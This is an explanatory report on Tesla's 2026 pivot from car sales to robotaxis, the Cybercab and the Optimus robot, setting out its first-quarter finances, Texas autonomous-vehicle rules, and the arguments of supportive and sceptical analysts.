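# Tesla's 2026 pivot to robotaxis after the end of the US electric-car tax credit

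## What Tesla sold and what it announced in April 2026

Tesla, Inc., based in Austin, Texas, makes electric cars and large batteries. Under its chief executive, Elon Musk, it has shifted its spending and public plans towards self-driving taxis and humanoid robots. The shift coincided with the end of a federal tax credit of up to $7,500, which American buyers of electric cars could claim until 30 September 2025. In April 2026 Tesla published its first-quarter deliveries and results, opened a driverless taxi service in two more Texas cities, and told investors that a car with no steering wheel had gone into production.

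### Where the money came from

In early 2026 Tesla still got almost all its revenue from new cars, used cars, repairs, charging and batteries. Its revenue from January to March was $22.39 billion, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator. Gross profit, in the last column below, is revenue minus the direct cost of what Tesla sold.

| Line of business | Revenue ($ billion) | Share of revenue | Gross profit ($ billion) |
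|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive | 16.23 | 72.5% | 3.42 |
| Services and other | 3.75 | 16.7% | 0.35 |
| Energy generation and storage | 2.41 | 10.8% | 0.95 |
| Total | 22.39 | 100% | 4.72 |

Research, administration and other running costs took up most of that gross profit, leaving $941 million in operating profit, about 4 cents per dollar of revenue.

Car sales made up $15.47 billion of the automotive line. Leasing added $381 million and regulatory credits $380 million. Tesla earns these credits under emissions rules and sells them to other carmakers at almost no cost to itself. The energy line is mostly Megapacks (industrial batteries for electricity grids) and Powerwalls (batteries for houses).

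Tesla books its taxi fares under "Services and other". On the April results call, chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja said this line includes service centres, used cars, charging, parts, insurance and "even our Robotaxi business" (Tesla, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Tesla gave no separate figure for the fares, but they were small. It attributed the line's 42% growth over the year to used cars, repairs, charging and insurance, and Musk said on the same call that he did not expect driverless revenue to be "super material this year".

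Tesla's car business depended on two models, the Model 3 sedan and the Model Y crossover. They made up 341,893, or 95%, of the 358,023 vehicles that Tesla (2026) reported delivering in the quarter. All other models, including the Cybertruck pickup, accounted for 16,130.

### The new products, and who answers for the driving

Tesla's driving products have similar names, and most of them run the same software. They differ in whether a person in the car is responsible for what the car does.

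Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is driver-assistance software that owners pay for. The driver touches a button on the screen and the car follows the route, changing lanes, stopping at junctions and turning across traffic, while the driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. Tesla states in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, its description for owners, that the software does not make the car autonomous and that the driver is responsible for speed and control whether it is on or off. The car also monitors the driver's attention, but owners may not treat the absence of a warning as permission to look away, according to the manual's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*.

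Full Self-Driving is Level 2 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering body. It was still Level 2 in August 2026, when TechSpot described how much routine driving owners had begun to hand over to it. Tesla counted 1.28 million paying users at the end of March. In Europe, Tesla now sells the product as Tesla Assisted Driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, traced the change to German complaints that the old name misled buyers.

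In unsupervised driving, no person supervises the car, as when a Model Y carries a passenger through Dallas with both front seats empty. This corresponds to Level 4, at which the system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped district, and can bring the car to a safe stop if something fails. Level 5 would have no such limits. The taxis' software is closely related to what owners use. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, said on the April call that the taxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston ran variants of version 14.3, which owners of newer Teslas received that month.

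Legally, though, the automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator whenever it is engaged, under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*. A traffic ticket goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorization, to the company holding that authorization. Tesla is both for taxis in its own fleet.

Tesla did not yet need an authorization in April, because the requirement became enforceable only on 28 May, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the state motor vehicle department's guide to the law. An applicant declares in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, meet federal rules and stop safely after a failure, and the department approves the application if it is complete. The certification that Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026) announced in May was therefore Tesla's own declaration.

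No private owner could use unsupervised driving in April. Musk guessed on the call that it would begin to reach customers' cars "probably in the fourth quarter". By October Tesla had moved the date to the second quarter of 2027, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, noted that the first step would be for owners to add their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet.

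A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Robotaxi, with a capital R, is Tesla's ride service, which it opened in Austin in June 2025. Customers order a car in an app and pay by the trip. One early ride after the April launches covered 2.25 miles and cost $6.15 (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators*).

Counts of Tesla's Robotaxis in this period include cars with safety drivers. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), the slide deck that accompanied its results, lists the San Francisco Bay Area service as having a safety driver. The person at the wheel there is responsible just as an ordinary owner would be. In Austin, more than 40 Robotaxis were operating in April, but only about a dozen ran without a safety driver, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026).

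All of those taxis were Model Ys, which have ordinary controls. The Cybercab is a two-seat car that Tesla designed for driverless use. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot take over and the car can only run unsupervised. Paid Cybercab rides began in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. At the December shareholder meeting, covered in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Musk explained that Tesla's staff remotely move cars that get stuck.

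Tesla is responsible for the driving of cars in its own fleet. At the same meeting, Musk said that Tesla would also sell "a few" Cybercabs in December. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* gives the price as $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month for the software. Texas requires no authorization when an individual owns an automated car for personal use. Under the wording of the statute, then, a ticket for a privately owned Cybercab goes to its owner, even though the car has no steering wheel.

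Optimus is Tesla's humanoid robot, and as with the cars, the issue is how much supervision it needs. Musk said on the April call that it would start with basic jobs in Tesla's factories and would need a manager to tell it broadly what to do. He envisioned another AI program as the manager and thought the robot could probably work for several hours between instructions. Nobody outside Tesla was using Optimus in April, but Musk expected that to change "sometime next year".

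### April 2026 in order

On 2 April, Tesla reported that it had built 408,386 vehicles in the first quarter, about 50,000 more than it delivered. Deliveries rose 6% from the same quarter of 2025 but fell short of the 370,000 or so that analysts had forecast. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, a well-known supporter of the company, called it an "underwhelming start" to the year, according to Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up*.

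That month Tesla also won approval in the Netherlands for FSD (Supervised), the version that requires a driver who remains responsible. Tesla hoped this would lead to approval in the rest of the European Union.

On Saturday 18 April, Tesla announced on X that its driverless Robotaxi service was open in Dallas and Houston. It posted maps of the two service areas and videos of Model Ys with nobody in the front seats, but did not give prices or the number of cars, as Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026) noted. The service ran without human monitors in both cities from the first day, an advance on Austin, where Tesla had begun with a monitor in each car.

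The roll-out was also very small. Robotaxi Tracker, an outside group that follows these fleets, counted two cars in Houston. They served about 24 square miles of suburbs, nearly 14 miles north-west of the city centre. The Dallas service area was about the same size but included downtown. Joann Muller, who covers transport for Axios, called the roll-out "pretty conservative" and noted that Tesla would want to show investors progress when it reported its results four days later. An outside group's count is weak evidence, but the later official figure was also small. When Tesla had to register its driverless vehicles with the state at the end of May, it listed 42 for all of Texas, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, listed 577.

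Tesla released its first-quarter results on 22 April. Revenue rose 16% from a year earlier, and net income rose 17% to $477 million. Musk told analysts on a call that day, "We have just started production of Cybercab."

Tesla was more cautious in its slides. In the table of its factories, it listed the Cybercab line in Texas as "Pilot Production" and entered a dash for annual capacity. Elsewhere in the slides, it said it had prepared the line "for start of production" and described what it expected from the Cybercab "once in production", which suggests production had not yet started. Tesla also described beginning pilot production in the quarterly report that Taneja signed that day.

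These statements can all be true. Pilot production is a kind of production in which a company builds a small number of cars to prove that the line works. Musk warned that output would be "very slow" at first and would climb steeply only towards the end of the year. Volume production, meaning output at commercial scale, is the stage that would change Tesla's business, and in April Tesla promised it for some time in 2026. In January it had said that the build-up would start in the first half of the year, according to RTÉ's *Tesla lifts 2026 spending plans by 25% as Musk funds AI* (2026).

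Tesla also wrote in that day's slides that the Cybercab would "begin to replace the existing Model Y fleet". The sentence comes from a passage about Robotaxi, so the fleet is more plausibly the Model Ys that Tesla runs as taxis, though Axios took it to mean that the Model Y, Tesla's best-selling car, might be phased out. Musk made a larger claim on the call when a Goldman Sachs analyst asked about new models, replying that "most of our production long term will be Cybercab".

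In the same hour, Musk said he hoped to have driverless service in about a dozen states by the end of the year. He conceded that Teslas with Hardware 3, the company's older onboard computer, could not drive unsupervised, and offered owners who had bought FSD for those cars a discounted trade-in or a replacement computer and cameras. The last Model S and Model X cars would leave the factory in Fremont, California, in early May to make room for an Optimus production line. Musk thought the line might start in late July or August but declined to predict its output rate. Taneja put 2026 capital expenditure, the money for factories, computers and other long-lived assets, at more than $25 billion.

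Supporters expect driverless rides and robots to become much larger businesses than cars, so they give little weight to a disappointing quarter of deliveries. Doubters see a carmaker with weakening sales and a stock-market value of about $1.45 trillion, much of which depends on a taxi service with a few dozen driverless cars and a robot that is not yet on sale. They disagree most about how soon Tesla can run a robotaxi service safely at scale and whether it will earn enough to repay the spending.

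## The case for the pivot, as Tesla and its supporters make it

Tesla's supporters point out that people use their own cars for only a small part of the day. On Tesla's July results call (Tesla, 2026), Ashok Elluswamy said this was "maybe a couple of hours a day", whereas a Robotaxi runs almost continuously. A carmaker earns most of its money on a car at the sale, while an operator of driverless taxis earns money on every trip until the car wears out and has no driver to pay. A taxi in use ten hours a day does the work of five private cars, so its owner can spread the price of one car over five times the miles.

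Cathie Wood, who founded the investment firm ARK, applies the same reasoning to cars that people already own. In August 2026 she argued that lending a car to the network for about an hour a day "would pay off your car in two to three years", as Switzer reported. For a $30,000 car, the owner would have to earn $27 to $41 for each hour lent, after charging, cleaning and Tesla's share. Even before those costs, that would take roughly five to seven fares an hour like the $6.15 one from April. Wood was less sure about lending out her own car, saying "Maybe my old one, but not my new one." She was joking, but many owners may feel the same way, and the argument is stronger for cars that Tesla owns.

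Even a fleet has idle hours, because people want to travel at the same times, and a company with enough cars for the morning rush has too many at 3 a.m. ARK expects pricing to address this, with low fares attracting people who do not take taxis now and better-off passengers paying more at peak hours, according to EconoTimes' *ARK Invest Assigns 80% of Tesla's 2031 Enterprise Value to Robotaxis* (2026).

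### Selling the software, with a car attached

Once Tesla has trained a driving system, installing it in one more car costs very little, and millions of Teslas are already on the road. Wood compares gross margins of 80% or more at software platforms with 15% to 25% on electric cars (quoted in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Cybercab robotaxi to add 10X value to the company by 2030*).

On Tesla's April call, Vaibhav Taneja told investors that the company now emphasised "FSD as a product and vehicle as only the delivery mechanism". Buyers are meant to choose Tesla for its driving software rather than for a particular car. Tesla was also replacing one-off purchases of FSD (Supervised) with monthly subscriptions. It wrote in its April slides that its insurance customers get a perfect safety score for every mile driven on the software, and that in some cases they save more on premiums than the price of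 the subscription.

There is decent evidence that buyers want the product. Taneja reported in July that about 55% of the cars Tesla delivered in North America from April to June had a subscription switched on at delivery, and that the number of paying users worldwide had reached nearly 1.5 million. But these figures measure demand for driver assistance, and they are little help in judging whether the car can operate without a driver.

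Pierre Ferragu, who covers Tesla for New Street Research, went further on the April call. Tesla had gained 180,000 paying users in a quarter when, by his estimate, it sold about 100,000 cars in North America, where most of those users live. He suggested that most North American drivers with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer, must already use FSD, and Elluswamy agreed. The gap between the two figures helps the supporters' case because it suggests that people are buying the software for cars they already owned. But one quarter's additions are not enough to show that most Hardware 4 drivers use FSD. At the end of March, paying users equalled about 14% of all the vehicles Tesla had ever delivered, although many of those vehicles are too old for the current software or are in countries that do not allow it.

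### Cameras and one trained system

Waymo and most other robotaxi developers combine cameras with radar, detailed maps and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras. Its neural network takes in video and outputs steering, braking and acceleration commands, and it learns from driving across the whole fleet. Supporters say this means the car needs fewer expensive parts and Tesla does not have to survey each city in detail before starting service there.

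Elluswamy said in July that each new city was taking less work and that the launch time would "trend towards zero", until Tesla could open whole states at once. A Wells Fargo analyst asked why Tesla kept adding cities when it had only dozens of cars in total, instead of filling one city first. Elluswamy replied that Tesla wanted to prove, to itself and to others, that the system was general. He made a similar point about Europe, saying that the software approved in the Netherlands had the same architecture and training procedure as the American version, with more European data.

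ARK estimates that a Tesla robotaxi would cost less per mile to run than Waymo's next model if both were equally busy. A more expensive car can still cost less per mile if it carries passengers for more of the day.

Elluswamy treats Tesla's driverless record so far as proof that cameras are enough, but 380,000 miles is little evidence for that claim. Musk also said that the system does not fully carry over to a new vehicle. The Cybercab has a new chassis, so Tesla must collect driving data from Cybercabs it has fitted with steering wheels and pedals before it can put large numbers on the road. The millions of Model 3s and Model Ys help, but they do not remove this step.

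### Keeping the margin in-house

Tesla plans to make the cars, develop the software and find the passengers itself, so it wouldn't have to share profit with other companies that did those jobs. When a Bank of America analyst asked in July about working with ride-hailing companies, Musk answered that Tesla would stay vertically integrated because he expected more demand than it could serve. In that case, a partner that brings in passengers would add little. He may be right about a few dozen cars in a large city, but a fleet of millions would need a way to find enough passengers.

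The plan extends to batteries, lithium refining and chips. Tesla designs the computers in its cars and intends to build a research chip plant in Texas for around $3 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, is to build the first phase of a much larger plant called Terafab. When Dan Levy of Barclays asked in April how much of the motive was to get cheaper chips, Musk denied that Terafab was a way to pressure suppliers and said that Tesla expected to run out of chips without it.

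Integration also concentrates the risk. Tesla pays for every stage itself, which is part of why its capital spending has risen sharply. A shortage at one stage holds back the rest. In April, for example, the bottleneck in its car production was battery packs, which it makes in its own factories.

### From the car to the robot

Supporters count Optimus as part of the same bet because Tesla is using the same method and team for both products. Elluswamy summarised both as "pixels in, controls out". The controls are steering and pedals in a car, and limb and hand movements in a robot. A user would give the robot a task much as a driver types in an address.

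The method needs data. For FSD, it comes from Tesla's customers, who had driven close to 10 billion miles on the system by April and paid for the cars that recorded them. Optimus has no such fleet, but Elluswamy argues that people can supply the data because the robot has roughly a human shape. He says it can learn from watching Tesla's factory workers, from internet videos and from a smaller set of careful demonstrations by a dedicated team. Large numbers of robots would then practise in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy and improve by trial and error.

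This is a reasonable research plan, and Tesla's experience with cars should help with it. But success in driving would be only modest evidence for success in household or factory work, where tasks vary far more and the robot must also control fingers. Musk expects Optimus to be the biggest product ever, but he said in July that it would also be the hardest thing Tesla had tried to manufacture at scale.

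### Would most Teslas be Cybercabs?

On a call in January, Musk said he expected "far more Cybercabs than all of our other vehicles combined", as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and guessed that people would eventually drive less than 5% of miles themselves. The Cybercab has two seats, and his reason, according to MarketBeat, was that trips with one or two people make up a large share of the miles travelled. Replying to Goldman Sachs on 22 April, he said that 90% of miles are driven with one or two people aboard, so "the vast majority of production should be Cybercab".

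He named no source for the 90%. The US government's National Household Travel Survey, which asks households how many people were on each trip, is the obvious check. The result would depend on whether one counts the miles cars drive or the miles passengers travel. Suppose cars carry an average of 1.3 people for 90 of every 100 miles driven and 3.5 people for the other 10. The fuller cars then account for a tenth of the vehicle miles but nearly a quarter of the passenger miles.

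If the 90% is a share of vehicle miles, the reading that helps Musk most, his inference holds up fairly well for a taxi fleet. The operator knows the size of the party at booking and can send a car to match. If every car lasts for the same number of miles, small cars will make up nine-tenths of the cars that wear out, and the factory should build nine of them for each larger one. The real share would probably be lower, though most of the fleet could still be small. Groups tend to travel at weekends and on holidays, so the fleet needs larger cars that stand idle in between, and some of those will become too old to use before they reach their mileage limit. A five-seat car can also take a single passenger when business is slow, which reduces the need for two-seaters.

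Households choose differently because they often buy a car for their fullest trip. A couple with two children may drive 90% of their miles with one or two people in the car and still need at least four seats for the rest. Such families would fit Musk's statistic exactly, but might not buy any Cybercabs. Some would buy one as a second car, or own one and rent a larger car for holidays, but how many would do so can't be worked out from a share of miles.

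The claim therefore depends on a premise Musk left out, that most people will stop buying their own cars and ride in fleets instead. Driverless technology does not guarantee this, since a family could own a driverless car and would still want the back seats. Musk did add that Tesla would make autonomous vehicles of different sizes. In its slides that day, Tesla predicted only that the Cybercab would become the most numerous vehicle in the Robotaxi fleet, a narrower claim that the mileage figure can support.

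### What supportive analysts assume

Analysts who like Tesla's shares tend to treat the car business as a small part of their value. In December 2025, Jed Dorsheimer of the investment bank William Blair valued the car business at $30 to $40 of a $475 share price, according to The Irish Times' *Tesla in 2026* (2025).

Dan Ives of Wedbush bases his case on milestones he expects Tesla to reach. He raised his price target to $600 on 26 September 2025 and thought Tesla could be worth $3 trillion by late 2026, according to Tesla North's *Wedbush Boosts Tesla Price Target to $600* (2025). According to Molla's *Dan Ives' rosy predictions for Tesla*, he expected Robotaxi to reach more than 30 cities in 2026 and volume production of the Cybercab to begin in April or May. He also thought the share of owners using FSD could rise from 12% to above 50%, and expected Tesla to take about 70% of the world's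 autonomous market over the next decade. Ives kept his $600 target in July 2026, when Robotaxi was in seven markets and Tesla was worth about $1.38 trillion.

Ferragu of New Street Research also raised his price target to $600, from $520, in January 2026. He left CES, the Las Vegas technology show, convinced that Tesla was years ahead in autonomy and that rivals were validating its approach, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets price target bump, citing growing lead in self-driving*. He must have meant a lead in method, since Waymo had far more driverless cars in Texas that spring.

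Piper Sandler's model is more detailed. In May 2026 the bank forecast the cash from 17 product lines, including FSD subscriptions and robotaxis, and valued them at about $400 a share, according to Guessing Headlights' *Is Tesla Giving Away Its Robot Business for Free?*. The other $100 of its $500 target was for Optimus, AI computing sales and anything else outside the model. The bank presented Optimus as nearly free at the market price. But the rest of the company is hardly cheap at the multiple behind the bank's valuation, which The Wealth Advisor's *Tesla* put at 233 times expected 2027 earnings, up from 180.

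Andrew Percoco of Morgan Stanley is less enthusiastic and rates the shares "Equal-weight", roughly a hold, but he too attributes most of their value to new businesses. The bank published the breakdown below in early 2026, and Zhitongcaijing's *Car delivery is the foundation, and physical AI is the engine* reported the July revision.

| Part of Tesla | Early 2026 ($ a share) | July 2026 ($ a share) |
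|---|---|---|
| Cars | 45 | 47 |
| Energy | 40 | 40 |
| Robotaxi | 125 | 125 |
| Network services, mainly software | 145 | 146 |
| Humanoid robots | 60 | 60 |
| Price target | 415 | 417 |

(The July parts add up to $418 because of rounding.)

Robotaxis and robots make up 44% of the July target, and adding software brings the share to 79%. The robot figure includes a 50% discount for the chance of failure. Percoco assumes about 30,000 robotaxis in 2030, when he expects Tesla to deliver 2.65 million vehicles, so the Cybercab's dominance would have to come much later. He values Tesla at $841 a share if nearly everything goes well and $137 if it goes badly.

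ARK is far more optimistic. Its model of 19 October 2026 values a Tesla share at about $4,400 in 2031, twelve times the price when the model was published, with robotaxis supplying 80% of the value of the business. ARK held about 2.76 million Tesla shares, worth roughly $1 billion, and the average Wall Street price target was $397.83 (Ehsan, 2026, *Cathie Wood's ARK Now Sees Tesla at $4,400 a Share by 2031*).

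ARK assumes that by 2031 Tesla will have deployed 8.1 million robotaxis and will earn $753 billion a year from rides. Tesla's total revenue would grow about fifteenfold in six years. The ride revenue comes to about $93,000 a year for each car, or $255 a day, and more if some of the 8.1 million have already been retired. ARK also assumes that Tesla will sell a million Optimus robots to outside buyers by 2031, with revenue of $212 billion. That is $212,000 a robot, so ARK must expect either very high prices or continuing fees. It names a slower robotaxi roll-out as the main risk.

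Supporters disagree about which new business matters most. Software for owners is the largest item in Morgan Stanley's valuation, while ARK left FSD subscriptions out of its earlier public model, from June 2024, because it expected the robotaxi business to be far larger, Asianet Newsable reported. That model predicted a share price of $2,600 in 2029, or about $350 without a robotaxi network, according to Fortune (2024). ARK called the scenario without robotaxis unlikely and left it out of its bear case, which was about $2,000 a share.

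## The case against the pivot, as doubting investors and analysts make it

Three days after ARK published its $4,400 forecast, GLJ Research repeated its advice to sell Tesla's shares, with a price target of $24.86, according to Bannon's *Glj Research Reaffirms “Sell” Rating for Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA)* (2026). Few doubters go that far. Others make two separate arguments, and an investor can accept either one and reject the other. Some think the shares cost too much for a company that still depends on car sales and earns less from them than it used to. Others object to the strategy. They say Tesla may well master driverless driving and still harm itself by letting its car models age.

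### Paying for profits that do not exist yet

Tully (2026), in *Tesla stock dives on news that it earned next to nothing*, made the financial argument in Fortune the day after Tesla's April results. To estimate Tesla's lasting earnings from cars and batteries, he subtracted $297 million for regulatory credits, which Musk expects to disappear, and $173 million for Bitcoin from its first-quarter profit of $491 million. That left $21 million. The same calculation over four quarters gave $2.13 billion. Tully multiplied this by 15, which he considered generous for a carmaker, to get $32 billion, or about 2% of Tesla's stock-market value. He called the other 98% "The Musk Magic Premium".

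Tully's Bitcoin adjustment looks like a mistake. On the April call, Vaibhav Taneja told investors that Bitcoin had fallen 22% over the quarter and that the resulting charge had reduced net income. The $173 million was almost certainly a loss, and Tully's method adds losses back, which would put core profit at about $367 million. But Tully also left in some one-off gains that Taneja mentioned on the same call: around $230 million from warranties and more than $250 million from tariffs that the energy business had paid earlier. Removing those gains, after tax, brings core profit back to roughly zero. The larger point changes little, since correcting the Bitcoin entry alone would lower the premium from 98% to about 97%.

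Most analysts who advised selling began their case with Tesla's car sales. In November 2025, Colin Langan of Wells Fargo had a price target of $120 and saw "widespread weakness" in deliveries across the United States, the European Union, China and South Korea (Siddiqui, 2025). According to Barchart, he reported in February that January deliveries in the four main markets he tracks had fallen 18% from a year earlier, and he considered the robotics and AI projects years away from profit.

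Ryan Brinkman of JPMorgan kept his price target for Tesla's stock at $145 in April, about 60% below the market price. Musk's only reply to the target was "lol", the Miami Herald reported. Brinkman cited the end of the tax credit, Chinese competition and the damage Musk's politics had done to Tesla's brand, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) down 20% in 2026* (2026).

GLJ analyst Gordon Johnson gives Tesla's new businesses some value. He prices each part of the company, including FSD and Optimus, by comparing it with competitors (Katje, 2026, *Tesla's Story Has Faded, Gordon Johnson Says*). His sell rating doesn't depend on a bad quarter. In March he expected more first-quarter deliveries than the Wall Street average (Insider Monkey, 2026, *GLJ Maintains Sell Rating on Tesla (TSLA)*), and more than Tesla delivered. But his valuation of $24.86 a share makes the whole company worth only about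 $93 billion. William Blair valued the car business alone at $30 to $40 a share, so Johnson's valuation is right only if the cars are worth much less than that and the robotaxis disappoint.

One reply is that shareholders are buying future profits, and JPMorgan later adopted a similar view. Rajat Gupta took over from Brinkman in May, and on 5 June he raised the bank's price target from $145 to $475 and its rating to neutral. He argued that investors now judge Tesla by its prospects in autonomy and robotics, which has separated the share price from car sales (Quartz, 2026). He also thought the market underrated how much of its own hardware and software Tesla makes (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

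The car business had changed little in two months, but a new analyst was covering the shares and had a different idea of what to measure them against. Gupta's first argument explains why the price is high but doesn't show that it is justified. The research firm Morningstar had made the same observation less enthusiastically in January, writing that "market sentiment" about robotaxis drove much of the valuation.

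Gary Black, who runs the investment firm The Future Fund, has a better answer to the argument that future profits justify Tesla's share price. On 1 September he pointed out that analysts' average estimate of Tesla's 2028 earnings was 28% lower than a year before, according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Warns Tesla Risks Falling Behind in the Self-Driving Race* (2026). Profits expected years from now can justify a high price today, but that argument is weaker if forecasts of those profits fall as the date approaches.

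Tully also asked how Tesla would pay for everything. Its operations had been bringing in about $4 billion in cash a quarter, while the April plan implied spending about $7.5 billion. In October Tesla cut its 2026 capital spending plan from $25 billion to $20 billion, and Taneja said operating cash would cover most of it. Haris Khurshid of Karobaar Capital asked whether Tesla had merely postponed the spending or whether the robotaxis and robots were running late, according to *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026), an account of the results by the Chinese news agency 财联社. Delays to the robotaxis and robots would weaken the supporters' case, but postponed spending alone would not.

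By then several doubters had adopted neutral ratings. Before the October results, 21 analysts rated the stock a hold (Jadeja, 2026, *Tesla Reports With 21 Analysts on Hold*). BNP Paribas Exane dropped its "underperform" rating that week and raised its target from $266 to $420 (Wallace, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Upgraded at BNP Paribas Exane*). In November, Jefferies cut its target from $400 to $375 (dpa-AFX, 2026, *JEFFERIES stuft Tesla auf 'Hold'*), and JPMorgan's stood at $430 (dpa-AFX, 2026, *JPMORGAN stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'*). Analysts who value Tesla for its robotaxis have to lower their valuations when robotaxi progress lags, as Deutsche Bank did in July when it cut its price target (Raghunath, 2026, *Deutsche Bank Slashes Tesla Stock Price Target Over Lagging Robotaxi Progress*).

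### Letting the cars grow old

Investors can object to the strategy while accepting nearly everything Tesla says about its software. Black's criticism is about the cars, and in April he thought Tesla had the "best full self driving product on the market" and complained that the company barely advertised it (Benzinga).

After the Model Y went into production in early 2020, Tesla launched only one new passenger model, the Cybertruck, before the Cybercab. China's BYD launched at least 17 SUVs between 2020 and 2025, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). Tesla dropped a planned $25,000 car in 2024 and later offered stripped-down versions of the Model 3 and Model Y at $37,000 and $40,000. It has no mass-market three-row SUV, a type that makes up 13% of American sales.

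Tom Libby of S&P Global Mobility told Reuters that Tesla's customer loyalty plunged in 2024 and recovered only after Tesla doubled its average spending on incentives. "The data show that Tesla is like any other brand," he said. Garrett Nelson of the research firm CFRA called Tesla's lineup "stale". Adrian Balfour, founder of the consultancy Envorso, disagreed. He thought Tesla's customers cared more about updatable technology than looks, and that the Model Y didn't need much redesigning.

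Carmakers in the United States overhaul a model every eight years on average, according to S&P. By that average, the Model 3, launched in 2017, is overdue, while the more important Model Y has until about 2028. The critics' complaint is therefore partly about the future, but carmakers have to start early because most of them, outside China, need more than two years to develop a model. Chinese firms can do it in two years or less. If Tesla waits to see whether robotaxis succeed before it starts on a new family car, it could face several lean years with nothing new to sell.

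Tesla's own plans make the objection stronger because they depend on selling cars. If the car is the "delivery mechanism" for FSD, as Taneja put it, then weaker demand for the car means fewer people will get the software. There will also be fewer cars on the road recording the driving data used to train it.

Even Dan Ives once made much the same argument. In April 2024 he wrote that it would be a "risky gamble" to skip the cheap car, then known as the Model 2, and go straight to robotaxis. Fortune (2024) reported that he expected that car to supply about 60% of Tesla's earnings growth over the following few years.

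Musk doesn't accept that a carmaker needs many models. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 he compared rivals' model ranges to the flip phones that Nokia kept redesigning while Apple developed the iPhone. When asked about new models in January 2026, Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said that Tesla was moving to "transportation as a service" (Electrek's *Tesla is committing automotive suicide*).

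On the April call, Mark Delaney of Goldman Sachs asked again about new models. Musk had recently posted that Tesla could develop a family vehicle, and there had been earlier talk of a compact one. "Cybercab is compact," Musk replied, adding that the only manually driven Tesla in the long run would be the new Roadster, a sports car. He conceded that the Roadster would not add much revenue. His reply more or less answered the question about a compact car, but Tesla would have no new family vehicle until it builds one of the larger autonomous vehicles he promised for later.

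In January, Black called the Cybercab a "major strategic mistake". He accepted Musk's figure that 90% of miles involve one or two people, but noted that only 1% of the cars consumers buy have two seats, according to Ashraf (2026), in *Fund Manager Gary Black Flags Doubts With Tesla Cybercab Design*. Half of that market would be 400,000 cars a year worldwide, while Tesla was considering making 2 million a year at full capacity. His estimate is probably too low, since today's two-seaters are mostly sports cars and a $29,990 car that drives itself would attract different buyers. It also leaves out cars that Tesla keeps for its own fleet. Still, it suggests that Tesla would have to use most of those 2 million cars in that fleet.

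Ending the Model S and Model X affected few sales, since together with the Cybertruck they made up only about 3% of deliveries in 2025. Black argued that Tesla had dropped the wrong vehicles, because the S and X were highly profitable and had loyal owners, while the Cybertruck had hurt the brand. In the third quarter of 2026, with the S and X gone, deliveries outside the Model 3 and Model Y fell 48% to 8,295. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's Cybertruck sales still unimpressive despite cheaper model*, estimated that 7,000 to 8,000 of them were Cybertrucks. Musk had once predicted hundreds of thousands of Cybertrucks a year. The Cybertruck is also an awkward example for Tesla's critics, because it was a new model and did not revive sales.

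Tesla doesn't seem to have abandoned its older cars. In April it was reportedly working on two new models, one of them cheaper and probably to be built in China. In November, mobiFlip's *Tesla bestätigt ein neues Model 3 für 2026* (2026) reported that the Cybercab's drive unit, which is more efficient and has fewer parts, would go into the Model 3 before the end of the year. Some of the money spent on the Cybercab may therefore improve the cars people already buy, although the new drive unit doesn't give buyers a car with a third row of seats.

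### Too few buyers or too few batteries

Tesla's most direct reply is that it could sell more cars if it could build more. Taneja said in April that the company had its largest first-quarter order backlog in more than two years and that battery packs were the "biggest limiter" on output. In October, Tesla also attributed weak car revenue and profit partly to a shortage of batteries for the cars in its backlog.

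If that is right, a new model would not help much for now, because it would compete with the Model Y for the same battery packs. But the claim seems hard to reconcile with the 50,000 cars that Tesla built and did not deliver in the first quarter. JPMorgan estimated Tesla's total unsold stock at a record 164,000 cars, according to Moneywise's *Tesla could crash 60%, JPMorgan warns with 'high caution'* (2026).

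Tesla could have had unfilled orders and unsold cars at the same time. Orders were rising sharply in France and Germany that spring, and unsold cars in Texas would not help buyers there. But a company that cannot keep up with its orders can usually raise prices, and in October Tesla also blamed a lower average selling price. That isn't conclusive, because the loss of the expensive Model S and Model X would lower the average by itself. Still, the lower average makes a battery shortage look like part of the explanation at best.

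### If every company can do it

Doubters also ask what driverless technology will be worth once several companies have it. By September, Black counted over a million paid driverless rides a week at Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese services of Baidu and WeRide. Nvidia was preparing to supply driving computers and software to other carmakers. Black expects unsupervised driving to become "table stakes", something a carmaker must have just to compete.

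In August Gary Black said that Wall Street's price targets for Tesla were lower than those of its fans because analysts assume it will develop driverless cars at about the same time as a handful of other companies. The technology will then "quickly become a commodity", according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Wall Street's Tesla Robotaxi Skepticism Comes Down to Market* (2026). If passengers see no difference between two driverless cars, they take the cheaper one. Each company then cuts its fares to keep its cars busy, until the fare barely covers the cost of the ride and the saving from removing the driver goes to passengers.

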